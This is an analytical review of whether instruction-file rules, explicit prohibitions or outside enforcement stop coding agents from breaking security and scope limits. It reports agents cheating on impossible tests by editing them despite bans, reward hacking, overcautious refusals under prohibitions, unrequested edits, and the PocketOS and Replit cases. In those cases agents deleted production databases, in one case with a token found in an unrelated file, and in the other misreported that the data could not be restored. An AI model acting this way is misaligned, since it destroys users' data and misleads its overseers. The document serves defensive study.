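A defender of the view could reply that naming a type of weakness still leaves the real requirement unstated. For example, "Avoid improper access control" does not specify who may read which invoices or where in the code to check. This objection is reasonable for requirements that depend on a policy, but less convincing for the password function, where a competent programmer warned about differences in response time would know nearly everything needed.

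The agent often listed the right type of weakness before writing vulnerable code, which suggests a different problem. Where its code worked but was insecure, its lists still included 56% of the correct types, compared with 67% where the code was secure. It listed 7.2 types per task on average, when the tasks had about 1.1 each, so it may have paid little attention to the right one. It may also have tried to protect against the weakness and made a mistake. In that case it neither missed the requirement nor put the task ahead of it, so a low security score alone isn't enough to tell which of those two explanations is right.

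Making the agent list weaknesses first also lowered the share of working solutions by seven percentage points. Some solutions that had been correct and secure under the general reminder no longer worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual cases. If so, stating the security requirement can create some competition between security and the task that didn't exist while the agent ignored security. Adding a long security checklist to an instruction file may therefore cause some features to fail.

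### Boundaries that the prompt left out

Agents also go beyond unstated limits on what they may change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks from 115 repositories and checks for 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Most of these behaviours involve changes that nobody requested, such as edits to unrelated files. Such changes can damage a project, but few expose anyone's data, so the results are more about boundaries in general than about security.

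The benchmark counts an environment-integrity violation when an agent changes its working environment unnecessarily, such as by installing packages or switching the project to another version. The highest rate for any combination of scaffold and model was 53%, in 200 runs of OpenHands, an open scaffold, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on system tasks, which required the agent to run or test a named function. The rate of edits to unrelated files reached 21.5% on file-management tasks (in OpenHands with the smaller Qwen3-Coder model) and 30% on system tasks.

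The example prompts were instructions to execute or test a named function in a named file, and they did not include these boundaries. Prompts in the benchmark averaged about 19 tokens, or roughly a sentence. The expectation that the agent would leave the repository and its dependencies alone was in the evaluation criteria, which the agent did not see. Most developers would probably share that expectation, but some would be happy for an agent to install a missing package to run a test.

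Do and colleagues then added twelve written rules to the prompt, including one that told the agent to make only the changes the task required and leave unrelated files alone. In the combination that had reached 53%, the share of runs with environment violations fell to 36.5%, a substantial improvement, especially as no rule specifically mentioned installing packages or switching versions. But with the rules, agents also failed more often to do what the user asked. Across all tasks, that failure rate rose from 40.1% to 46.9% in OpenHands and from 32.1% to 44.0% in smolagents, another scaffold.

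The researchers' proposed remedy, CODE-KIT, uses a second language model to select the rules and special tools relevant to each task. One tool can change the body of a single function and nothing else in the file. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT cut the average rate of unwanted behaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and agents failed fewer tasks. Results for particular behaviours varied widely:

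- Environment violations in the combination that had reached 53% fell to 35%, barely below the 36.5% achieved with written rules alone.
- Edits to unrelated files in the combination that had reached 21.5% fell to 1%. In the same runs, however, excessive use of computing resources rose from 0.5% to 21.5%.

Do and colleagues conclude that these are "action-control failures" and not gaps in knowledge that better prompting could fix. Their results only partly support this. The fall from 53% to 36.5% suggests that some violations occurred because nobody had stated the boundary, and a rule against installing packages might have prevented more. But the same model had a rate of 11% on system tasks in smolagents, which gave it no separate terminal tool. The requests came from the same benchmark, so a missing rule can't explain why the rate was almost five times higher in OpenHands.

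The 53% figure is also less certain than the 21.5%. A program found edits to unrelated files by comparing the repository before and after each run, but a language model judged whether the agent had damaged its environment. The model agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample, but agreement was close to zero after correction for chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to how rare violations were in much of the sample, so a judge could agree with people most of the time without being good at finding violations.

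### Rules that the agent had acknowledged

A missing rule can't explain a violation by an agent that has already acknowledged the rule. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment with o3, both late copies had to promise not to use the restricted tool, yet their honesty depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

Defenders of the view can still argue that an agent may acknowledge a rule at the start of a session but not remember it when it acts. An agent might confirm that it will leave the access policy on, spend two hours on failing queries, and then switch the policy off without connecting the command with its earlier promise. That would still be an omission, and the finished code alone can't rule it out. Voria and colleagues found that agents follow some written rules consistently and others almost never, but they deliberately examined the code and not the agents' reasoning.

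This view can't explain cases in which the agent mentions the rule while breaking it. If the session record shows the agent noting that the policy must stay on, then switching it off because the demo is about to start, the agent had the rule and recognized that it covered that command. Repeating the rule more prominently would add nothing the agent hadn't already considered.

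## The view that explicit prohibitions change what agents do

On this view, a prohibition works better than a rule that states an aim, because the developer has already decided which actions to rule out. Many security rules state an aim, such as keeping customer data safe, and leave the agent to work out which actions would defeat it. If an agent has already considered a rule and gone ahead anyway, repeating the rule in capitals is unlikely to help, but rewriting it as a prohibition might.

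### How a prohibition could work

The simplest effect of a prohibition is to add a reason against an action that the task alone doesn't discourage. In the invoicing app, the page test passes after either repair, but a written rule against disabling the access policy gives the agent a reason to prefer the safe one.

Naming the shortcut in the rule also makes it harder for the agent to present the shortcut as a fix. An agent told only to keep data safe could switch off the policy and report that it had corrected a misconfigured table. In the weighted-choice model, a rule with a weight of 0.5 is enough if it names the action and the agent counts a full violation, but it fails on the first attempt if the agent counts the shortcut as half a violation.

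A named action is easier to check as well, for the agent itself as much as for a reviewer.

A prohibition can also offer the agent a permitted way to stop. In the weighted-choice example, the agent stopped following a rule with a weight of 0.5 after its attempts at the proper repair failed. If it values "stop and report" at 0.50, it follows the rule again, because the shortcut scores only 0.43. An agent that valued reporting at 0.40 would still switch the policy off.

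### Tests that no honest solution can pass

The most direct experiment on wording concerns cheating on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Under the instructions, the specification took priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the ideal score was zero.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (103 difficult programming problems) and SWE-bench (349 bugs from real projects). Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" alteration changed a single expected value, for example from the correct answer, 2, to 3. A "conflicting" alteration kept the correct check and added another that required a different result for the same input.

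For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original human fix or with no fix. Some faulty tasks remained. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. The SWE-bench rates are therefore less exact than they look.

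Zhong and colleagues tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three versions of Claude (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. On the SWE-bench tasks, the models could read and edit the test files and received feedback when a submission failed. Even with the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. Cheating was rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

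Every prompt variant included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", yet editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' and Qwen3-Coder's successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a check and argued in a comment that the original expectation made no sense. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any string, which satisfied two contradictory checks without editing the test file.

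### What the wording changed

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four contained the ban on modifying tests.

| Prompt | What else it told the model |
|---|---|
| A | Follow the specification and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Look for flawed tests and explain them; correct code matters more than passing flawed tests |
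| D | Look for flawed tests; on finding one, stop and explain it; don't tailor the code to pass the tests |

With prompts A and B, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of tasks. With prompt D, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference to how many of the original, solvable tasks the models completed.

The models in this comparison had no tools for editing files, so the ban on modifying tests didn't restrict them, and they could still cheat through the code they submitted. Prompt D prohibited that as well. This is the best available evidence that a prohibition works when it covers the action the agent would otherwise take. But prompt D also told the model to stop, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two instructions.

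Wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Replacing the strict prompt with one similar to B raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. One possible reason is that the scaffold conflicted with the strict prompt's instruction to stop. It required a fixed number of turns and returned each failed submission with feedback, which prompted models to try again even after they had correctly refused.

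The researchers then let a model that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on the original tasks fell relatively little. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's cheating. For the OpenAI models, being able to end the task with a report made far more difference than the strict wording alone, as the weighted-choice model would predict if those models gave the report some value.

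Other results only partly support this explanation. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models on these tasks from 33% to 38%, which is consistent with failed attempts making the shortcut more attractive. But models cheated more on tasks that had originally been easy. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the alteration makes every task impossible to solve honestly, and cheating on a complicated task may take more work.

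### Later models and other benchmarks

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, and results for newer models come mainly from other benchmarks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) did use problems from *ImpossibleBench*, in experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. But every condition included a rule against modifying, deleting or bypassing tests, so the experiments cannot show what effect the rule had.

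*BAITBENCH* (2026) compared prompts with and without a rule. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used AI judges to decide whether an agent's final solution exploited them. Across seven agents, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule about producing valid results lowered the rate by 6.21 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9.5 points. The effect is real but small, since five of the seven agents hacked more than half the time.

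Some newer models may cheat less even without a new rule. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that confirmed reward hacking generally rose with successive model releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The runs differed in whether agents could reach the network or a project's history, where answers may be stored, so differences in access could explain some of the pattern. A lower rate of cheating also doesn't show how these models respond to a prohibition that keeps them from finishing a task.

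### Whether rule files help agents finish tasks

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is often relevant to this debate because of its title. The researchers collected 679 instruction files from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules, and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. They used about 1,500 of those runs to find SWE-bench tasks that the agent solved sometimes but not always. The main comparison used 58 of these tasks, where a rule could help or hurt.

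Without rules, the agent solved 50.0% of these tasks. It solved 63.8% with expert-written rules, and the same share with randomly chosen files from other projects. Rules written for the wrong kind of project and rules with their sentences shuffled helped somewhat less, though the differences between the sets of rules could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any structured instructions may make the model work more carefully.

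The 13.8-point gain is eight tasks out of 58, and no single comparison with the baseline was statistically significant. The researchers rely on all seven sets of rules doing better than no rules, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven comparisons use the same baseline, which was measured with one run per task. When the researchers repeated the no-rules condition three times in another experiment, the average was 60.3%, which would reduce the gain to 3.5 points.

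To find out which rules mattered, Zhang and colleagues took a set of 18 expert-written rules and removed them one at a time, using 35 tasks. Three removals lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three rules were prohibitions:

- Not refactoring unrelated code was worth 20.0 points, or seven tasks.
- Not installing new dependencies (outside software packages) unless absolutely necessary was worth 8.6 points, or three tasks.
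- Not modifying unrelated files was worth 5.7 points, or two tasks.

Four rules appeared to do harm, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. The other 11, including two more prohibitions, made little difference. One of those prohibitions forbade changes to the project's build or test configuration. The split between helpful prohibitions and harmful instructions disappears if the cut-off is ten points instead of five. In a separate comparison of rule types, the agent solved 60.3% of tasks with a file of ten safety rules, slightly fewer than the 63.8% it solved with ten rules about tools and process.

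More importantly for security, these figures all measure task success. Zhang and colleagues did not score whether the agent obeyed the rules, and SWE-bench's tests check whether the agent fixed a bug without breaking existing features. Refactoring unrelated code can make those tests fail, so a rule against it helps the agent reach its goal, whereas a rule against disabling an access policy can make the goal harder to reach. And if random rules work as well as expert ones, the benefit comes mostly from having rules at all, but a security prohibition is useful only if the agent obeys that particular prohibition.

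A broader test found that instruction files did little to help agents complete tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects. Only the 12 projects had instruction files written by their developers. Those files raised the share of resolved tasks by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Files generated by a language model lowered the share slightly, which could also be due to chance, and increased costs by 20–23%.

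The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues selected their tasks from a set of 500. If the rules changed nothing on the tasks they left out, eight extra tasks would be only 1.6% of the full set.

### Whether agents act on what the file says

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the instruction files had a clear effect on what agents did. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Some of this gap may exist because files tend to mention tools that a project already uses. Still, the agents' failure to resolve more issues doesn't seem to come from ignoring their instructions.

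Agents may even follow an instruction file that is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code rather than the file from 4.2% to 91.4%. A short text can evidently change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but choosing a package manager or a coding convention rarely requires the agent to give up on its task.

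Developers act as if written rules work. For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues extracted 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI coding tools. They also surveyed 99 developers, 77.78% of whom said that correcting the AI's errors was a reason they changed their rules. This figure is sometimes misreported as the share of corrections that add a prohibition.

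In the projects' own records, however, only 32 of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason were corrections, and 22 of those added a new rule. The researchers also treated the appearance of a "do not" rule as one sign of a correction. Their data therefore can't show how often developers respond to an error with a prohibition, although the researchers describe this as the typical response.

Cai and colleagues also checked whether projects followed a rule more closely after developers added or changed it. Across 160 such changes, average compliance in the projects' code and other files rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. A language model judged compliance, and the sample included only rules that a simple script could check, such as where files belong. This doesn't establish that the rules caused the improvement, because a developer who adds a rule may also correct the code by hand.

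Security rules made up 290 of the 7,310 rules, or about 4%. Developers seldom changed them, but 61.9% of the changes were deletions, or only about 13 rules. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers give up on abstract security rules because such rules are hard for a model to follow and can make it overly defensive. They recommend naming a concrete code pattern or using a security scanner. The deletions alone don't show why developers removed the rules.

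### Objections to prohibitions

Some developers worry that a rule naming a forbidden action, such as switching off the access policy, might give an agent the idea. *BAITBENCH* offers some support, because DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the validity rule than without it. But on average across models, the rule reduced hacking, and in *ImpossibleBench* the prompt that described the shortcut most fully produced by far the least cheating. Neither experiment properly tested the objection, which would require comparing a rule that names the action with an equally strict rule that doesn't. In the invoicing app, an agent that investigates an empty table will probably come across the policy anyway, so the rule reveals little.

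More seriously, a prohibition covers only the cases its author foresaw. The ban on modifying tests, for example, does not cover other ways of cheating, and models without file-editing tools still cheated on most tasks under prompts A and B. Making the test files read-only prevented edits, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

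Defenders of this view can reply that a prompt should forbid the result as well as the action. Prompt D ruled out tailoring the code to the tests by any method, without listing every cheat, such as operator tricks or call counters, and that was enough for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench. But a general clause requires more judgement from the agent, and o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks. A prompt can combine the advantages of specific and general prohibitions by naming the likely shortcut and then the result that makes it unacceptable.

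Prohibitions can also make an agent too cautious. Zhang and colleagues tested rules one at a time on 17 tasks the agent normally solved, and it failed four of them under the rule against installing dependencies. The evidence of harm is weak because the agent solved only 88.2% of the 17 tasks when rerun without rules, so it would have failed about two by chance. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 18 of the 99 developers reported that the AI often ignored their rules or that rules had unwanted side effects, such as too much restriction. The answer combines both complaints, so it doesn't show how common excessive caution is. Do and colleagues also found that agents failed more often to do what the user asked when given the twelve written rules they tested.

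A prohibition's drawbacks seem to depend on how it treats legitimate work. In *ImpossibleBench*, neither the strict prompt nor the option to stop and report a problem reduced performance much on solvable tasks. But those models had the specification and could tell when a test contradicted it. An agent faced with an empty page has less information, and if stopping is too attractive, it may report a problem that a few more edits would have solved.

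### Rewriting a weak rule

Suppose the invoicing project's instruction file has only one line about data security: "Handle customer data securely and follow best practices for database access." An agent could switch off the access policy without recognising that it had broken this rule. The rule also doesn't cover what to do about an empty page.

*AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from coding agents' recorded mistakes, offers a useful pattern. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid and how to proceed safely, along with any authorised exceptions and the evidence required. Applied to the invoices, the rule might read:

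When a customer page or query returns no rows, a coding agent should check that the query carries the signed-in user's identity, because an empty result may mean that the access policy is working. The agent should never disable or loosen the policy, or connect through an account that bypasses it, and no fix may let one customer read another's data. It may change the policy only if the request explicitly asks for that change, which a request to fix a page does not. The agent should instead pass the user's identity from the web request to the query. If two different attempts fail, or it can't edit the code involved, it should leave the policy unchanged, stop and report clearly what it tried, which is an acceptable result. Before reporting success, it should run a test with two customers, confirm that neither can see the other's invoices, and include the result in its final message.

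The database reports no error, so the opening condition ties the rule to a symptom the agent will see. The prohibition names the one-line switch and two ways around a literal ban on it, and its last sentence covers methods the author did not think of. The instruction to pass on the user's identity gives the agent a way to complete the task, so the agent is less likely to refuse needlessly.

Requiring two attempts before a report is a compromise. The rule allows a report only after real work, or when the code is out of reach, so that the agent doesn't stop too soon. The number is a judgement call, and a team with a complicated sign-in system might choose a higher one. The exception is meant to keep the agent from refusing when a developer really does want to change who can see invoices.

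The two-customer test matters most if the agent misjudges the rule, because it makes a leak show up as a failure instead of looking like success. The agent could still skip the test or misreport the result, so a reviewer should rerun it.

The surrounding software must also let the agent stop. If an automated system sends the task back until the page test passes, it recreates the fixed number of turns in *ImpossibleBench* and undermines the permission to report. The rule's position in the file is probably less important. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) varied file size, the position of an instruction and other features of file structure across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, he found no detectable effect on compliance. But the instruction he tested was to add a simple code annotation, which took the agent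 almost no effort.

A team can test the rewritten rule on a copy of the project that contains invented customers. It should run the empty-page task repeatedly with no rule, with the old rule and with the new one, and count how often the agent leaks invoices in each case. The runs with no rule are necessary because an agent that obeys a rule might have behaved the same way without it. For this reason, *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following in coding agents, labels its rules by whether they go with or against what an agent does unprompted. The team should also include some pages that are empty because of an ordinary bug, and count how often the new rule makes the agent stop when it could have fixed them.

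## The view that only enforcement outside the model can be relied on

Even the longer rule for the invoicing app only makes the agent less likely to switch off the access policy. Supporters of outside enforcement think that isn't good enough for actions that must never happen. They would make those actions impossible, or have a program catch them, and treat the instruction file as advice.

### Why a low rate of violations may still be too high

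Much of their case is that even rare violations add up. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every thousand cases where breaking it would help, and that the cases are independent. A company whose agents meet a thousand such cases has a 63% chance of at least one violation. One violation hardly matters for a formatting rule, but one violation of the access policy can irreversibly expose every customer's invoices to strangers. Testing can't easily rule out such a low rate either. Even if an agent obeyed the rule in all 300 test runs, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

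An outside check also works whatever the agent's reason for breaking the rule. An agent that never noticed the rule and one that put the demo ahead of the rule send the same command, and a database that rejects the command stops both. A team can therefore protect itself without finding out which explanation is right.

The effect of a written rule, by contrast, depends on the agent that reads it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, four coding agents received the same 278-word rules file. One line required a special key on any request that a program might send twice, so that a repeated payment request, for example, takes effect only once. Codex applied this requirement to parts of the software where the task hadn't asked for it, which the line's wording allowed. Codex passed 99.0% of the experiment's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by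 less than 2.5 points. The line was a badly fitting requirement, not a security prohibition, but the result suggests that a team can't assume a rule will have the same effect with a different agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

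To do that, the agent needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete storage. The agent made a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and no confirmation was required. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

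The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had lost their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered it, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back.

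By Crane's account, the project had explicit safety rules. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with both Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules, so it isn't clear which text the agent was quoting. The rule named commands for git, the program that manages a project's version history, and didn't mention database volumes. The agent said that deleting a volume was far worse than the actions the rule named, and most people would agree. But because the rule didn't name that action, the case is a poor test of whether explicit prohibitions work. It shows more clearly that developers can't count on an agent to extend a prohibition to a worse action its author didn't name.

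The explanation is also weak evidence of the agent's reasons. The agent wrote it afterwards, when asked what had gone wrong, and a language model can compose a plausible confession from the session record whatever caused its earlier actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot itself. One such detail is the agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it did guess this, even a rule against deleting production data might have failed, because the agent wouldn't have recognised its call as a violation.

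In an earlier case, from July 2025, the instruction did cover the action. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that the coding agent from Replit, an online development platform, had deleted his production database during a code freeze, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

### What would have limited the damage

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the facts. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that developers could already restrict a token to one project or one environment within it, but that PocketOS's token had the broadest access because Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Neither is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products.

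They largely agree that the remedy is to limit each token to what its task needs and to prevent programs from destroying data instantly. A token restricted to staging would have made the call fail, even if the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. The company announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the delay to the API. Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files that won't run if an AI agent invokes it.

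A delay, however, helps only with damage that people can undo. Once a stranger has read a customer's invoices, 48 hours make no difference.

### Turning an instruction file into checks

Restricting tokens deals with a few dangerous operations, but an instruction file may contain dozens of smaller rules, each needing its own check. Sharma's ContextCov system writes those checks automatically in four steps.

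1. It divides the instruction file by its headings, and a language model rewrites each item so that it makes sense alone. "Use pytest", under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", becomes a rule that backend tests must use the pytest tool.
2. The model sorts the rules into four groups, covering commands, patterns in the code, project structure that a program can verify, and design principles that need judgement.
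3. For the first three groups, a coding agent writes a short program that detects violations. For design principles, it writes instructions for a language model that will act as judge. Developers can read, edit or disable any check before using it.
4. While the agent works, ContextCov intercepts the commands it monitors and runs the relevant checks first. If one fails, the command doesn't run, and the agent receives a message naming the rule it broke. Other checks examine the code and the project's structure and report where a violation is. The judge only gives warnings, because it may be mistaken.

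With these checks in place, the build command prohibited by the Visual Studio Code rule won't run. ContextCov applies ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm", which names a package manager, as a ban on three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct an overly broad block, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed.

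Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks predate instruction files, so a language model wrote one for each project from its existing documentation and settings. ContextCov divided these files into 665 segments and produced 788 checks, 93 of which relied on the judge. Sharma doesn't report what share of the rules became checks, and we can't calculate it from these totals because one segment may produce several checks and another none. For scikit-learn, 12 segments produced only nine checks. Security rules may be harder to convert than most. Using a different method, Voria and colleagues obtained accepted checking scripts for 48.5% of observable security rules, compared with 62.9% of all observable rules. About three in ten of the accepted scripts they sampled were wrong.

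On the projects' existing code, ContextCov's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined 384 of them and judged 82.8% to be correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. The 82.8% figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. It would probably be lower for rules that agents rarely break, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, code checkers raised 31 flags for problems such as unsafe database queries, and all 31 were false alarms.

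Sharma then compared three ways of running an agent based on GPT-5.2. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of the agent's final code changes had no violations that the checks could detect. With ContextCov's feedback, that share was 88.3%, and the remaining violations all concerned code patterns, not commands or project structure. When a second language model reviewed the agent's work against the file, the share was only 50.3%. ContextCov and the reviewing model could each send the work back up to five times.

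The comparison is biased towards ContextCov, because the checks that scored the final changes had also told the agent what to fix. An agent could pass a faulty check and still break the intended rule. The number of bugs fixed, a more independent measure, rose from 159 to 172 of the 300, so the checks don't seem to have kept the agent from doing its work. Sharma didn't measure security rules separately and presents ContextCov as protection against a well-intentioned agent's mistakes, not as a security sandbox that could contain an attacker.

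### Four ways to protect the access policy

In the invoicing app, a team could use several kinds of outside enforcement, and they protect different things.

| Method | What it can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit in the scaffold | Refuses a command that would change the policy | Changes it doesn't recognise as policy changes |
| Restricted credential | The database rejects policy changes from the agent's account | Changes the agent writes into files for someone else to apply |
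| Automated review | Holds any code change that touches the policy until a person approves it | Commands the agent runs directly on a live database |
| Security test | Fails if one customer's page shows another's invoices | Pages and kinds of access that no test covers |

A restricted credential gives the firmest protection against the one-line switch. The team gives the agent a database account that can read and write invented invoices but can't change policies, so the database rejects the change however the agent words the command. The team doesn't need to foresee every harmful action, because it lists what the agent may do and the database rejects everything else.

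This protection fails if the agent can reach a more powerful credential, as it could at PocketOS. It is easy to expose such a credential by mistake. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested how agents treat credentials, among other things, and its set-up accidentally left API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys, but no run used another company's key.

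A permission limit is easier to add because many scaffolds already have a setting for it, but it restricts which commands the agent can run, regardless of the data involved. It could block a developer's harmless change to a test database while allowing page code that requests the wrong customer's invoices. Automated review has a similar weakness. A simple program can find every code change that mentions the policy but can't tell which are dangerous, so a person has to decide. A language model could make a first judgement, but it might be wrong, and that risk led Sharma to let ContextCov's judge only warn.

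The two-customer test is the only one of the four that checks the security property itself. It detects the leak whether the agent disabled the policy, loosened it or made a mistake in the proper repair. But it covers only the pages someone has written it for, and it runs only after the agent has made the change. It should also run from a copy the agent can't edit, since agents sometimes weaken tests to make them pass.

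These methods work well together because each covers some of what another misses. The restricted credential protects the live database, review catches policy changes in the project's files, and the test catches leaks in the page's own code.

### What written rules still have to do

Defenders of written rules can accept all of this and reply that outside enforcement covers only some of what developers want. For example, a rule that the agent should tell the developer whenever a fix changes who can see customer data is clear enough to follow, but it would be hard to write a program that detects when the rule applies. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a way to carry a developer's correction into a coding agent's later work, using ordinary programs to check the rules they can and a language model for rules that need interpretation. The method activates a check only if it gives the right verdict on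 all of its three to nine trial cases. A clear rule with no reliable check stays as written guidance.

Blocks also depend on someone foreseeing what to forbid. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a filter between the agents and a simulated service stopped all 11 forbidden requests because the experimenter had listed them in advance. Nobody at PocketOS had thought to list deletion by a token meant for web domains. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem, as supporters of outside enforcement can point out, but it causes more refusals during legitimate work, which tempts developers to grant broader access. Abdelwahab similarly explains that the easiest path gave the PocketOS token more access than the work required.

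A refusal can cause trouble if the agent has no instruction about what to do next. The PocketOS deletion began with credentials that didn't work, and the agent looked for a way around the problem when it could have stopped. The weighted-choice model shows why a block might not be enough. After failed attempts, the proper repair scores 0.20. Suppose the team has blocked the one-line switch, but another unsafe change has a 0.60 chance of filling the page and an effort penalty of 0.15. That change scores 0.45, so an agent that gives no value to reporting failure will choose it. A written rule with a weight of 0.5 that forbids the leak by any method lowers that score to −0.05. The agent then returns to the proper repair, or stops and reports if it values a report at 0.50.

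*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* offers a small example of a rule and a request filter working together, in a situation much like PocketOS's. The agents had a credential that didn't work, and a file they didn't need for the task contained a more powerful token. Without a rules file, the OpenCode agent, running a DeepSeek model, used that token in all five runs. With a rules file that told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task, no found token reached the service in five runs, though in one the agent tried an administrator's token on a destructive request and the filter blocked it. Five runs are too few to establish the rule's effect, and the other two agents didn't use the token even without the file. But the rule addressed the agent's search for another credential, while the filter was built only to stop particular requests.

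## Whether agents miss written rules or override them

When an agent breaks a written rule, the right fix depends on whether it missed the rule or overrode it. A missed rule needs clearer wording or better placement, while an overridden one needs a stronger deterrent or a check outside the model. Ordinary repository work is a good place to start because most rules there don't block the task, unlike in experiments that deliberately make a rule conflict with the goal.

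### How often agents follow rules in ordinary work

The broadest evidence comes from finished code. Voria and colleagues matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had made in public GitHub projects. One language model extracted rules from the files, and another wrote a short script to check each rule against the changed files. Of 14,902 candidate rules, 2,053 remained. The others were too vague, could be followed or broken without leaving a trace in the files, lacked an accepted script, or did not apply to any of the commits.

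On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some.

These rates are rough. The median rule had three relevant commits, and about a quarter of the rules had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. Only 71.3% of the sampled scripts were correct. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Compliance can also look too high, because most scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing to check. The researchers excluded commits that touched no file of the relevant type, but some irrelevant ones probably remained. They couldn't determine which error had the greater effect.

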